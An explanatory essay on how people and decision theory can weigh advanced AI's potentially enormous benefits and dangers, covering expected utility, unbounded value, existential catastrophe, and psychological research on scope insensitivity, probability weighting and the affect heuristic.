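# Judging and deciding about a technology with unbounded upside and unbounded downside

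## What does it mean for a technology to have unbounded upside and unbounded downside?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one of a small group of technologies from which informed people expect both enormous benefit and enormous harm, up to human extinction. Psychologists study whether people can judge a prospect so large and so mixed. Philosophers and economists study whether the usual method of decision, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, still works when the values have no limit.

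In April 2026, Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, told the podcaster Sam Harris that AI is "a positive infinity thrown at your brain of positive benefit" and at the same time "a negative infinity of risk" (*Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Tristan Harris borrows an image from his co-founder, Aza Raskin, in which you can see the benefits with one eye and the risks with the other, but cannot open both eyes and see the two together in depth. He also holds that the upsides do not prevent the downsides, which can destroy the world that the upsides need.

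Harris makes a claim about the stakes (they have no limit in either direction), a claim about psychology (intuition cannot combine the good and the bad into one judgement) and a claim about choice (the danger should weigh more than the promise). None of these follows from the others. People could be bad at weighing mixed prospects even when the stakes are modest. A cautious person could give danger extra weight while seeing both sides clearly. Infinite stakes, taken literally, do not support caution, because the sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss is undefined.

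### What people hope for and what they fear

The largest hopes are for automating research. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that once machines can produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth, and in some models consumption becomes infinite. But income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification and the internet spread. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will break this pattern, but he expects "weak links" to slow the change, meaning tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold up everything around them. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

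*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. That gain is large but far from unbounded. The blog's author suspects that health may matter more than output in the end, if AI-based research gives the average person several more decades of healthy life.

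On the downside, Jones (2026), in a talk also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes two dangers. Someone could use AI to do great harm, for instance by designing a virus deadlier than Ebola that takes three months to cause symptoms. People could also lose control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns against worrying only about loss of control, since a perfectly obedient system would still be a catastrophe in the hands of a doomsday cult. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

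Jones argues that the potential benefits and dangers of AI are correlated. AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the world where it raises living standards most, because both effects come from the same power. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point about technology in general, writing in a 1955 essay quoted by Nielsen that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. A forecast that AI will cure cancer is therefore no reassurance about its dangers, and may be a reason to take them more seriously. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects will spread slowly, expect less benefit and less danger.

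The correlation does not extend to timing. As Jones points out in his 2026 essay, large gains require automating nearly all the weak links in an economy, while an attacker needs to break only one. A system that is superhuman at writing software but mediocre at everything else could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory years before it produced economic gains on the scale optimists expect.

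### Probability, utility and expected value

Decision theorists compare such prospects using probabilities and utilities. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how good it is for the chooser or for society. To calculate an option's expected value, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. When the values are utilities, this sum is usually called expected utility. The standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

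The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order but the distances between them change. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

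That flip matters a good deal for AI. Almost everybody would rank a flourishing future above the present and the present above extinction. People who agree on this ranking can still reach different verdicts, because the verdict depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, and on the probabilities.

Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not, although the average payout is 10,000 ducats for both. Each further ducat adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. One of the most consequential assumptions in the debate is whether the sum of these shrinking additions grows without limit or approaches a ceiling.

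### Three senses of "unbounded"

Taken literally, an infinite outcome is better, or worse, than any finite amount of anything else. Blaise Pascal's wager has this form: eternal life has infinite value, so any chance of it outweighs every worldly loss. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, explains that standard theory has no place for such an outcome because a utility function assigns only real numbers, and infinity is not a real number. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) includes a case that matches Tristan Harris's phrase almost exactly, a coin flip that yields infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so standard theory cannot be used to decide whether to accept the flip.

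Physics gives reasons to doubt that anyone will ever face a gamble with unbounded stakes. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that under known physics the part of the universe people can affect has finitely many possible states, so the best state is only a finite number of steps above the worst. They also calculate that at 2 percent annual growth the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years, a period in which the speed of light confines humanity roughly to the Milky Way. Even if people turned the entire mass of the galaxy into human beings, each producing a million dollars of value a year from the start, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.08 percent a year.

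Sandberg and Manheim concede that physics may be wrong and that infinities deserve a very small probability above zero. This is awkward because even a tiny chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value. They answer that infinities conditional on physics being wrong may have no bearing on actual decisions.

"Unbounded" can also describe the scale of value rather than any single outcome. Utility is unbounded above if the scale has no ceiling, unbounded below if it has no floor, and bounded if it has both. On a scale without a ceiling, every outcome has a finite value, but for each one there could be another that is better by any given amount. Whether utility is bounded depends on the chooser's values as much as on the technology. Jones shows that under several utility functions that economists commonly use, even infinite consumption cannot raise utility above a fixed maximum, while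 under others, including the logarithm, utility rises without limit. The same abundance could therefore have an unbounded upside for one society but not for another.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so extinction forfeits only what people would otherwise have enjoyed. That loss grows without limit only if the value of the future does. For utility to have no lower limit, some outcomes would have to be worse than extinction, such as mass suffering that could always last longer or affect more people.

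Most people who call stakes unbounded probably use the word loosely, to mean that the likely effects are very large and that there is a small chance of far larger ones. This is also the most natural reading of Harris's phrase. Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of a benefit worth 50 and a 1 percent chance of one worth 10,000. The likely case contributes 49.5 to the expected value and the unlikely case contributes 100, so most of the expected value comes from the case people know least about. This difficulty arises even when no outcome has infinite value.

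### Four asymmetries

Giving danger more weight than promise requires some asymmetry between them. People commonly appeal to four asymmetries, and they can easily switch from one to another in the middle of an argument.

The worst outcome may be further below the present than the best outcome is above it, but the definitions do not guarantee this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, propose the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event after which the expected value of the future is much greater than before, and suggest the origin of life as a probable example. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise describes events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Which side is larger depends on the utility function and the starting point. If utility has a ceiling and prosperous people already live close to it, they can lose more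 than they can gain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that someone who measures every outcome against the best future humanity could reach has to count a missed eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. By that measure, refusing a technology could be as grave an error as misusing it.

Losses and forgone gains also differ in whether they can be reversed. Extinction is the clearest case of ruin, a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible, whereas a benefit that people forgo this year may still be available in ten (though not to those who die in the meantime). But a loss can be huge without being certain to be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction"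 of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it an existential catastrophe as soon as the regime took over, because most of the expected value would be lost at that point. They would call a later escape a eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

A technology's gains also depend on people surviving its harms. In Harris's example, a cancer drug cannot stop an engineered plague, but the plague can leave nobody to take the drug. This dependence is different from irreversibility, though the two are often confused. A permanent dictatorship could still hand out cancer drugs, so an irreversible harm need not destroy the gains. A cyberattack on the financial system, another of Harris's examples, could wipe out the growth that AI had brought, but people could rebuild afterwards. Dependence is real, but it is a weaker reason for extra caution than it sounds, because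 an expected-value calculation already includes it. The outcome in which everyone dies contains no cures, so adding a further penalty for losing them would count the same loss twice.

The remaining asymmetry is in who bears the loss. Harris had used his formula about two weeks earlier, in late March 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification. Its host, Nate Hagens, replied that the positive infinity is for "a tiny fraction of humanity" and the negative infinity for everyone else. That fits lost jobs and mass surveillance better than extinction, which would also kill the owners of AI companies. The stronger argument is that AI laboratories, as Jones says in his talk, "do not internalize the risks to all of us". A company that keeps much of the gain and bears little of the expected loss will accept gambles that society as a whole would refuse, even if everyone agrees on the odds. But people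 outside the industry may not all want more caution. Jones's 2023 paper points out that poorer people would be more willing than the rich to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. An unequal division of gains and losses matters much more for who should have a say in the gamble than for how heavily its dangers should count.

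## How do people judge very large stakes and very small probabilities?

Psychologists have mostly studied the two components of expected value, the size of the stakes and their probability, separately. People make large errors in judging both, and these errors lead to too much worry in some cases and too little in others. Some of the most quoted findings are also weaker than their reputation suggests.

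### Saving birds and saving people

Scope insensitivity means that people's concern or willingness to pay tends to grow far less than the stakes do. The best-known demonstration concerns wild ducks and geese that died after landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay for rules requiring covers on the ponds. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The main comparison used 855 of the 1,205 questionnaires collected. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average was only a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

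A companion survey of 1,607 people found a similar result. Half put a value on a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills, and the rest did so for one that covered both small and large spills. When people could name any sum, they offered more on average for the programme that covered only small spills.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have studied a similar effect with human deaths, which they call psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people viewed an aid programme that would save 4,500 lives more favourably when the refugee camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Slovic compares this to the way people sense brightness, where a candle stands out in a dark room and disappears in a lit one. The first death in a disaster shocks people, but hardly anyone feels the difference between 87 deaths and 88. Unlike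 in the bird survey, the number of lives saved stayed the same and only the size of the camp changed, so people were responding to the proportion saved. People who judge this way should find extinction very striking, since it kills everyone.

One explanation for these results is that people rely on feeling instead of calculation. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuation by calculation, which keeps responding as amounts grow, from valuation by feeling, which depends mostly on whether the thing is present at all. A picture of one oil-soaked bird produces much the same feeling regardless of the number shown with it. The evidence for this explanation is modest. According to FORRT's database of replications, the one recorded attempt to repeat the work had mixed results. It supported the idea in one of the original experiments, but the effect explained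 only about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2 percent in the original.

### What do willingness-to-pay surveys measure?

The bird survey came out of the legal fight that followed the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such harm by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. Alaska commissioned a survey of this kind for its case against Exxon. Exxon paid for the bird survey, and Desvousges and colleagues reached a conclusion that suited the company, that the method was too unreliable for setting damages.

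It is hard to tell how much the funding mattered. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from Exxon. In a preface to the same edition, William Desvousges recalls responding to a list of topics that Exxon had sent to its economists, and thanks its staff for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". He says he expected the survey to pass the test and was surprised when it failed.

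Other economists dispute that the failure is typical. Richard Carson argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that most such surveys probably pick up differences in size, and notes that Exxon sponsored much of the criticism. The argument has lasted decades, and Whitehead (2024) is still answering Desvousges and two co-authors, who had accused him of a dozen mistakes in an earlier exchange about a related test. He admits one mistake but says it doesn't change his conclusions.

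Boyle's foreword also raises probably the best objection to reading the bird survey as a fact about human concern, which is that each shopper saw only one number. Few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of ducks, and the survey, unlike a shop, gave them nothing to compare it with. Boyle cites later work in which people who chose among several options side by side responded more to size.

The companion survey gives another reason for doubt. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000 for the oil-spill programme, 34 percent said yes, but only 3 percent of those who named their own figure went that high. Many of those who said yes were probably expressing approval of clean water rather than a willingness to pay $1,000. If so, the nearly equal amounts people offered for 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds show mainly that a dollar figure is a poor way to express how much one cares. That weakens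 the bird survey as evidence of numbness, but it also means governments cannot find out how much people value avoiding a catastrophe just by asking them for a price.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third was far worse than the step from the first to the second, because only the third ends human history. He expected most people to disagree.

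Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of this question. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. The study used 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 percent or the one from 80 to 100 percent. In the basic version, only 50 of 213 chose the step from 80 to 100 percent.

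Other groups read altered versions, and Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who thought the final step, to 100 percent, was worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with nothing said about the future | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
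| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the basic version and the one with the good future, the share rose from 37 to 77 percent. The main pattern held in three samples, but the sterility result was not statistically significant in the United States.

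Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and overlook the future. The zebra and sterility versions make the immediate harm less horrifying, and the reminder directs attention to the future. But the most common answer in the basic version, that the first step is worse, is correct if only deaths count, because four times as many people die in the first step as in the second. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the people who would never be born matter, and philosophers disagree about that too.

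The reminder is more telling because it doubled the share in both countries without containing anything people could not have worked out for themselves. Some of the original answers were evidently not considered opinions, though a reminder in bold type may also have led people to guess which answer the researchers wanted. The good future, unlike the reminder, changed the facts of the case. Most people apparently accept that how bad extinction would be depends on what it would prevent. Someone who expects an advanced technology to bring an extraordinary future therefore has more reason to fear extinction than someone who expects more of the same.

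Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking said the final step was worse. People committed to this cause therefore answer the question differently from the public, but this does not show that reflection leads people to their view, because many of them had joined a movement in which Parfit's argument is familiar.

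### Does it change what people want done?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans how likely extinction is within a century and how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. The median estimate of the chance was 5 percent, but the median threshold for top priority was 30 percent. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

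The answers also depend on whether people compare extinction with other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments. When another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and just ahead of transport.

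In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about the city made the larger stakes clearer and lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. That is still very high for anyone who counts expected deaths, because the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. By that reckoning, someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should put extinction first at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 percent.

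The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. The team also gave about half of another 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of the trainees solved the practice problems, but the training had no detectable effect on how they divided resources. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained group.

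Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untrained group averaged −0.68, while the comparison group in the city experiment averaged +0.54. Both groups were similar Americans who answered similar questions two months apart, so the order and wording of the questions may have mattered more than the lessons. People may also have sensible reasons for their priorities that the surveys did not measure, such as a stronger duty to those suffering now or doubt that governments know how to reduce the risk.

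### How much does a 1 percent chance count?

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people actually choose between gambles. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much the outcome influences the choice. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated these weights from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median student valued a 1 percent chance of winning $200 at $10, five times its expected value. A 1 percent chance of losing $400 seemed as bad as a sure loss of $14, though the expected loss was $4.

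They summarised the pattern with this formula, where p is the probability and w(p) its weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further g falls below 1, the more people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance of a gain, the numerator is 0.01^0.61, or 0.060, and the denominator is 1.090. The weight is therefore 0.055, which means people treat a 1 percent chance of a gain like a 5.5 percent chance. They treat a 1 percent chance of a loss like a 4.0 percent chance, and a 99 percent chance of a gain like a chance of about 91 percent.

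By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people give an unlikely danger more weight than an equally large and equally unlikely benefit, even though they weight the small probability itself more heavily for gains. The students would risk an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $200, and the median estimate was that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. A 1 percent chance of a loss therefore counts 0.040 × 2.25, or about 0.09, against 0.055 for an equal chance of an equal gain, so the danger gets about 1.6 times the weight of the benefit.

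The finding that people exaggerate small probabilities is one of the sturdier ones in this field. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho applied the same formula to other experiments and estimated g at 0.56. The effect also appears when the sums are large, so carelessness about small sums can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

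But the formula should not be extended from stakes of three months' income to the future of civilisation. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fit well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, which excludes even the 1 percent case. As probabilities approach zero, the formula inflates them by a factor that grows without limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a gain would be weighted at about 220 times its actual probability, and there is no evidence that people behave like that. In their 1979 paper, they suggested that people either exaggerate extremely unlikely events or ignore them, which is more plausible but much harder to use for prediction.

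Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that the weights people give to probabilities change with the outcomes, and cited some evidence that the weighting curve bends more when the outcomes are far apart. If so, a prospect that ranges from extinction to paradise would distort judgement more than their gambles did. The students in their study knew the exact odds, but nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe from a new technology, and people treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

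### Do strong feelings drown out the odds?

Many writers on risk say that people neglect probability when an outcome is emotional, so that they react to the possibility of a disaster and hardly at all to its likelihood. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the most quoted experiment on this idea, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss. When the chance of getting the prize was only 1 percent, 70 percent did. A tiny chance of a kiss apparently kept more of its appeal than a tiny chance of money.

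The result did not replicate in a much larger test. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice, and 51 percent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The new test did not cover the electric shocks in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which are closer to the fear of a catastrophe, and FORRT's entry on that paper lists no other replication. Frightened people may still neglect probability, but the kiss experiment is no longer good evidence that they do, so anyone who dismisses public fear of AI as probability neglect needs better support.

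### Risks people read about and risks they live with

In all these gambles, the researchers told people the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when people have to discover the odds themselves. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for real money.

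One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who had pressed the buttons. Students who had pressed the buttons were also less drawn to rare gains. Offered a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 points or a 25 percent chance of winning 3, 12 percent of them chose the larger prize, compared with 64 percent of those who read the odds. The results closely matched those of an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, and later researchers have found this gap between the two groups many times.

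Small samples are much of the explanation. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times each. With seven presses, the chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10 percent probability is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this is sampling error, not anything odd in how people weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting. The dispute matters less for public policy than for psychology, because on either account a person who has never experienced a disaster may ignore the risk of one.

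Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination as an example. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, and they worry. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without ever seeing a seizure, and does not worry.

The same split could easily appear over a powerful technology. Someone who reads that there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe may treat it as 4 percent, while someone who has used the technology every day for years and seen only minor mistakes may treat it as zero, even though both could look up the same information. A long record without disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a person who lives to 80 has a 92 percent chance of never seeing it.

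Insensitivity to size can outweigh an exaggerated probability. A certain loss of 2,000 birds and a 1 percent chance of losing 200,000 have the same expected loss. Somebody who valued the birds as the Atlanta shoppers did, and weighed the odds as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, would pay $80 to prevent the certain loss but only about $3.50 (0.04 × $88) to prevent the gamble. This person exaggerates the probability fourfold and still cares far too little about the larger disaster. Nobody has run that exact experiment, and real people may combine the two errors differently, but the example shows why a tendency to exaggerate small risks does not imply that the public worries too much about extinction.

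Experience can eventually correct a doctor's view of a vaccine, because a doctor who sees enough patients will see a few seizures. People can't learn about the risk of human extinction this way, because nobody will ever have lived through one.

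## Can people keep a great benefit and a great danger in view together?

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge a gain or a loss by itself, but advanced AI offers both. People can and do regard a technology as both useful and dangerous, but they tend to let one overall feeling about it determine how useful and how dangerous they think it is. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means the sense that a thing is good or bad. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Tristan Harris's view that nobody can see the benefit and the danger together in depth.

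### Why dangerous things seem useless

People usually rate the technologies they consider risky as low in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two measures and linked it to people's overall opinion of each technology. People who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

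The pattern is odd because risk and benefit probably rise together in the world, at least loosely. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reason that a very beneficial activity may be safe or dangerous, but one with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it if it were. This is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

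The hypothesis is more convincing for advanced AI because, as Jones argues, its benefits and dangers come from the same power. Yet a person guided by a single feeling about AI would fear it less after hearing about its successes in medicine.

### Rating hazards in a hurry

If feelings produce the pattern, it should grow stronger when people have less time to think. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia. The students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides, nuclear power plants and bicycles, on a 7-point scale. Some rated all the risks first, and the rest rated all the benefits first. About half had unlimited time. The others saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered.

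The results are correlations between risk ratings and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means that benefit ratings fall in a straight line as risk ratings rise, 0 means no linear relation, and +1 means that both rise together in a straight line.

| What the correlation compares | Hurried students | Unhurried students |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average ratings of different items | −0.69 | −0.62 |
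| One student's ratings of different items, averaged over students | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different students' ratings of the same item, averaged over items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The top two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, because their extreme ratings strengthened the pattern.

Every row changes in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's reputation suggests. The difference in the middle row was only borderline statistically significant, even on a lenient test. For nuclear power, the correlation was −0.30 among hurried students and −0.07 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The unhurried students also spent only 127 seconds on their risk ratings, compared with 101 for the hurried students, a difference of about one second per item. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people judge when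 they spend an afternoon on the question.

The bottom row shows that among the unhurried students, those who thought an item riskier than their classmates did were only slightly less likely to think it beneficial. This is still some evidence that people can judge risk and benefit separately.

### Learning about one side only

In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked more than 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. No text gave information about both risks and benefits.

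One text described nuclear power's good safety record and said that the Three Mile Island accident had harmed nobody's health. Readers' average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention them.

Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. A text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. In those 331 cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent. So in just over half of these cases, a student who changed one rating did not make the matching change to the other.

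Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment, but not the one with the clock, with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The main result held. People rated benefits about 1.0 point lower after reading that the risks were high, and about 0.7 higher after reading that the risks were low. They rated risks about 0.6 lower after reading that the benefits were high, but reading that the benefits were low did not make a technology seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may provoke stronger feelings than benefits do, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

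For food preservatives, natural gas and nuclear power, bad news about risk damaged a technology's reputation for usefulness more than good news about usefulness improved its reputation for safety. If the same is true of AI, warnings of catastrophe will make people doubt its benefits more than promises of cures will calm their fears. People would then give the danger extra weight without having decided to. This is only an extrapolation, and the size of the effect could be quite different for AI.

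### Is it really a matter of feeling?

The experiments with texts show that changing one judgement can change the other. They do not show that feelings link the two, because nobody measured the readers' feelings about each technology. As Efendic and colleagues point out, some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Others may answer a question about risk by giving the risk that remains after they allow for the benefit. A reader could also reasonably infer from a good safety record that competent people run the industry, and that they probably produce useful electricity too.

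People tend to rate riskier activities as less beneficial, and evidently not because researchers ask them about both risk and benefit. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation with 64 activities and 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third both. The correlation between average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 in the group that rated both and −0.86 between the two groups that each rated one.

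However, correlations this large are weaker evidence than they look. The list included reading a book, vaccination, having an affair and taking ecstasy. Reading is safer than ecstasy, and most people would say it does more good, so even a careful analyst with no feelings could produce a strong negative correlation on such a list. The experiments with texts are better evidence because they change only the information and keep the technology the same.

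Skagerlund and colleagues also found large differences between people. In the group that rated both sides, individual correlations averaged −0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.33. In a separate study of university students, the strength of the correlation was tied mainly to cognitive reflection, the ability to notice and override an intuitive wrong answer. This variation is more consistent with a habit than with a fixed mental limit.

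### Mixed feelings

Research on emotion suggests more directly that people can have opposite feelings at once. In 2001, the psychologists Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo reported that most people they surveyed in ordinary situations felt either happy or sad, but many felt both just after watching the film *Life Is Beautiful*, moving out of a college dormitory or graduating.

Cacioppo also helped develop the evaluative-space model, which treats positive and negative evaluations as partly independent rather than as opposite ends of one scale. *Beyond Positive or Negative*, a study of university students' attitudes to AI, uses this model to explain why a student might see AI as both an opportunity and a threat, since the abilities that help people with their work could also replace them.

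Mixed feelings rule out the most literal version of Harris's claim, but not a milder one. Larsen and his colleagues showed that people can feel happy and sad at the same time, but their work does not address how well people weigh such feelings when they make a decision. A new graduate who feels both has nothing to decide, whereas a person who is both thrilled and frightened by AI may not know whether to support it.

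### Risk and benefit in the public's view of AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a roughly representative sample of 1,100 Germans. Each person read 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI improves our health" and "AI is misused by criminals", and rated how risky each development would be for them personally and how useful it would be. People who saw more risk on average saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64.

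*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same team put these questions to 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and found a correlation of only −0.30. If ratings follow bell curves, the public's correlation of −0.64 implies that about 14 percent of the public see both more risk and more benefit than the median person in their group. The experts' correlation implies that about 20 percent of them do. The figure would be 25 percent if the two ratings were unrelated and zero if they were perfect opposites, so seeing a lot of both is unusual among the public but quite possible.

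The survey's design probably exaggerates the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements, and someone who happened to get crime, surveillance and warfare would report high risk and low benefit whatever they thought of AI as a whole. The experts' statements came from the same list, so random selection is unlikely to explain all of the public's figure of −0.64. The statements also mostly describe single effects. Criminal misuse is nearly all harm and better health is nearly all benefit, so a person who rates them in opposite ways isn't failing to see two sides of the same thing.

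Outside AI, *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users* reports a correlation of −0.31 among about 800 Germans who take supplements, close to the figure for AI experts. Perhaps people who know a product well judge its risks and benefits more separately, but three figures from different questionnaires are weak evidence for this.

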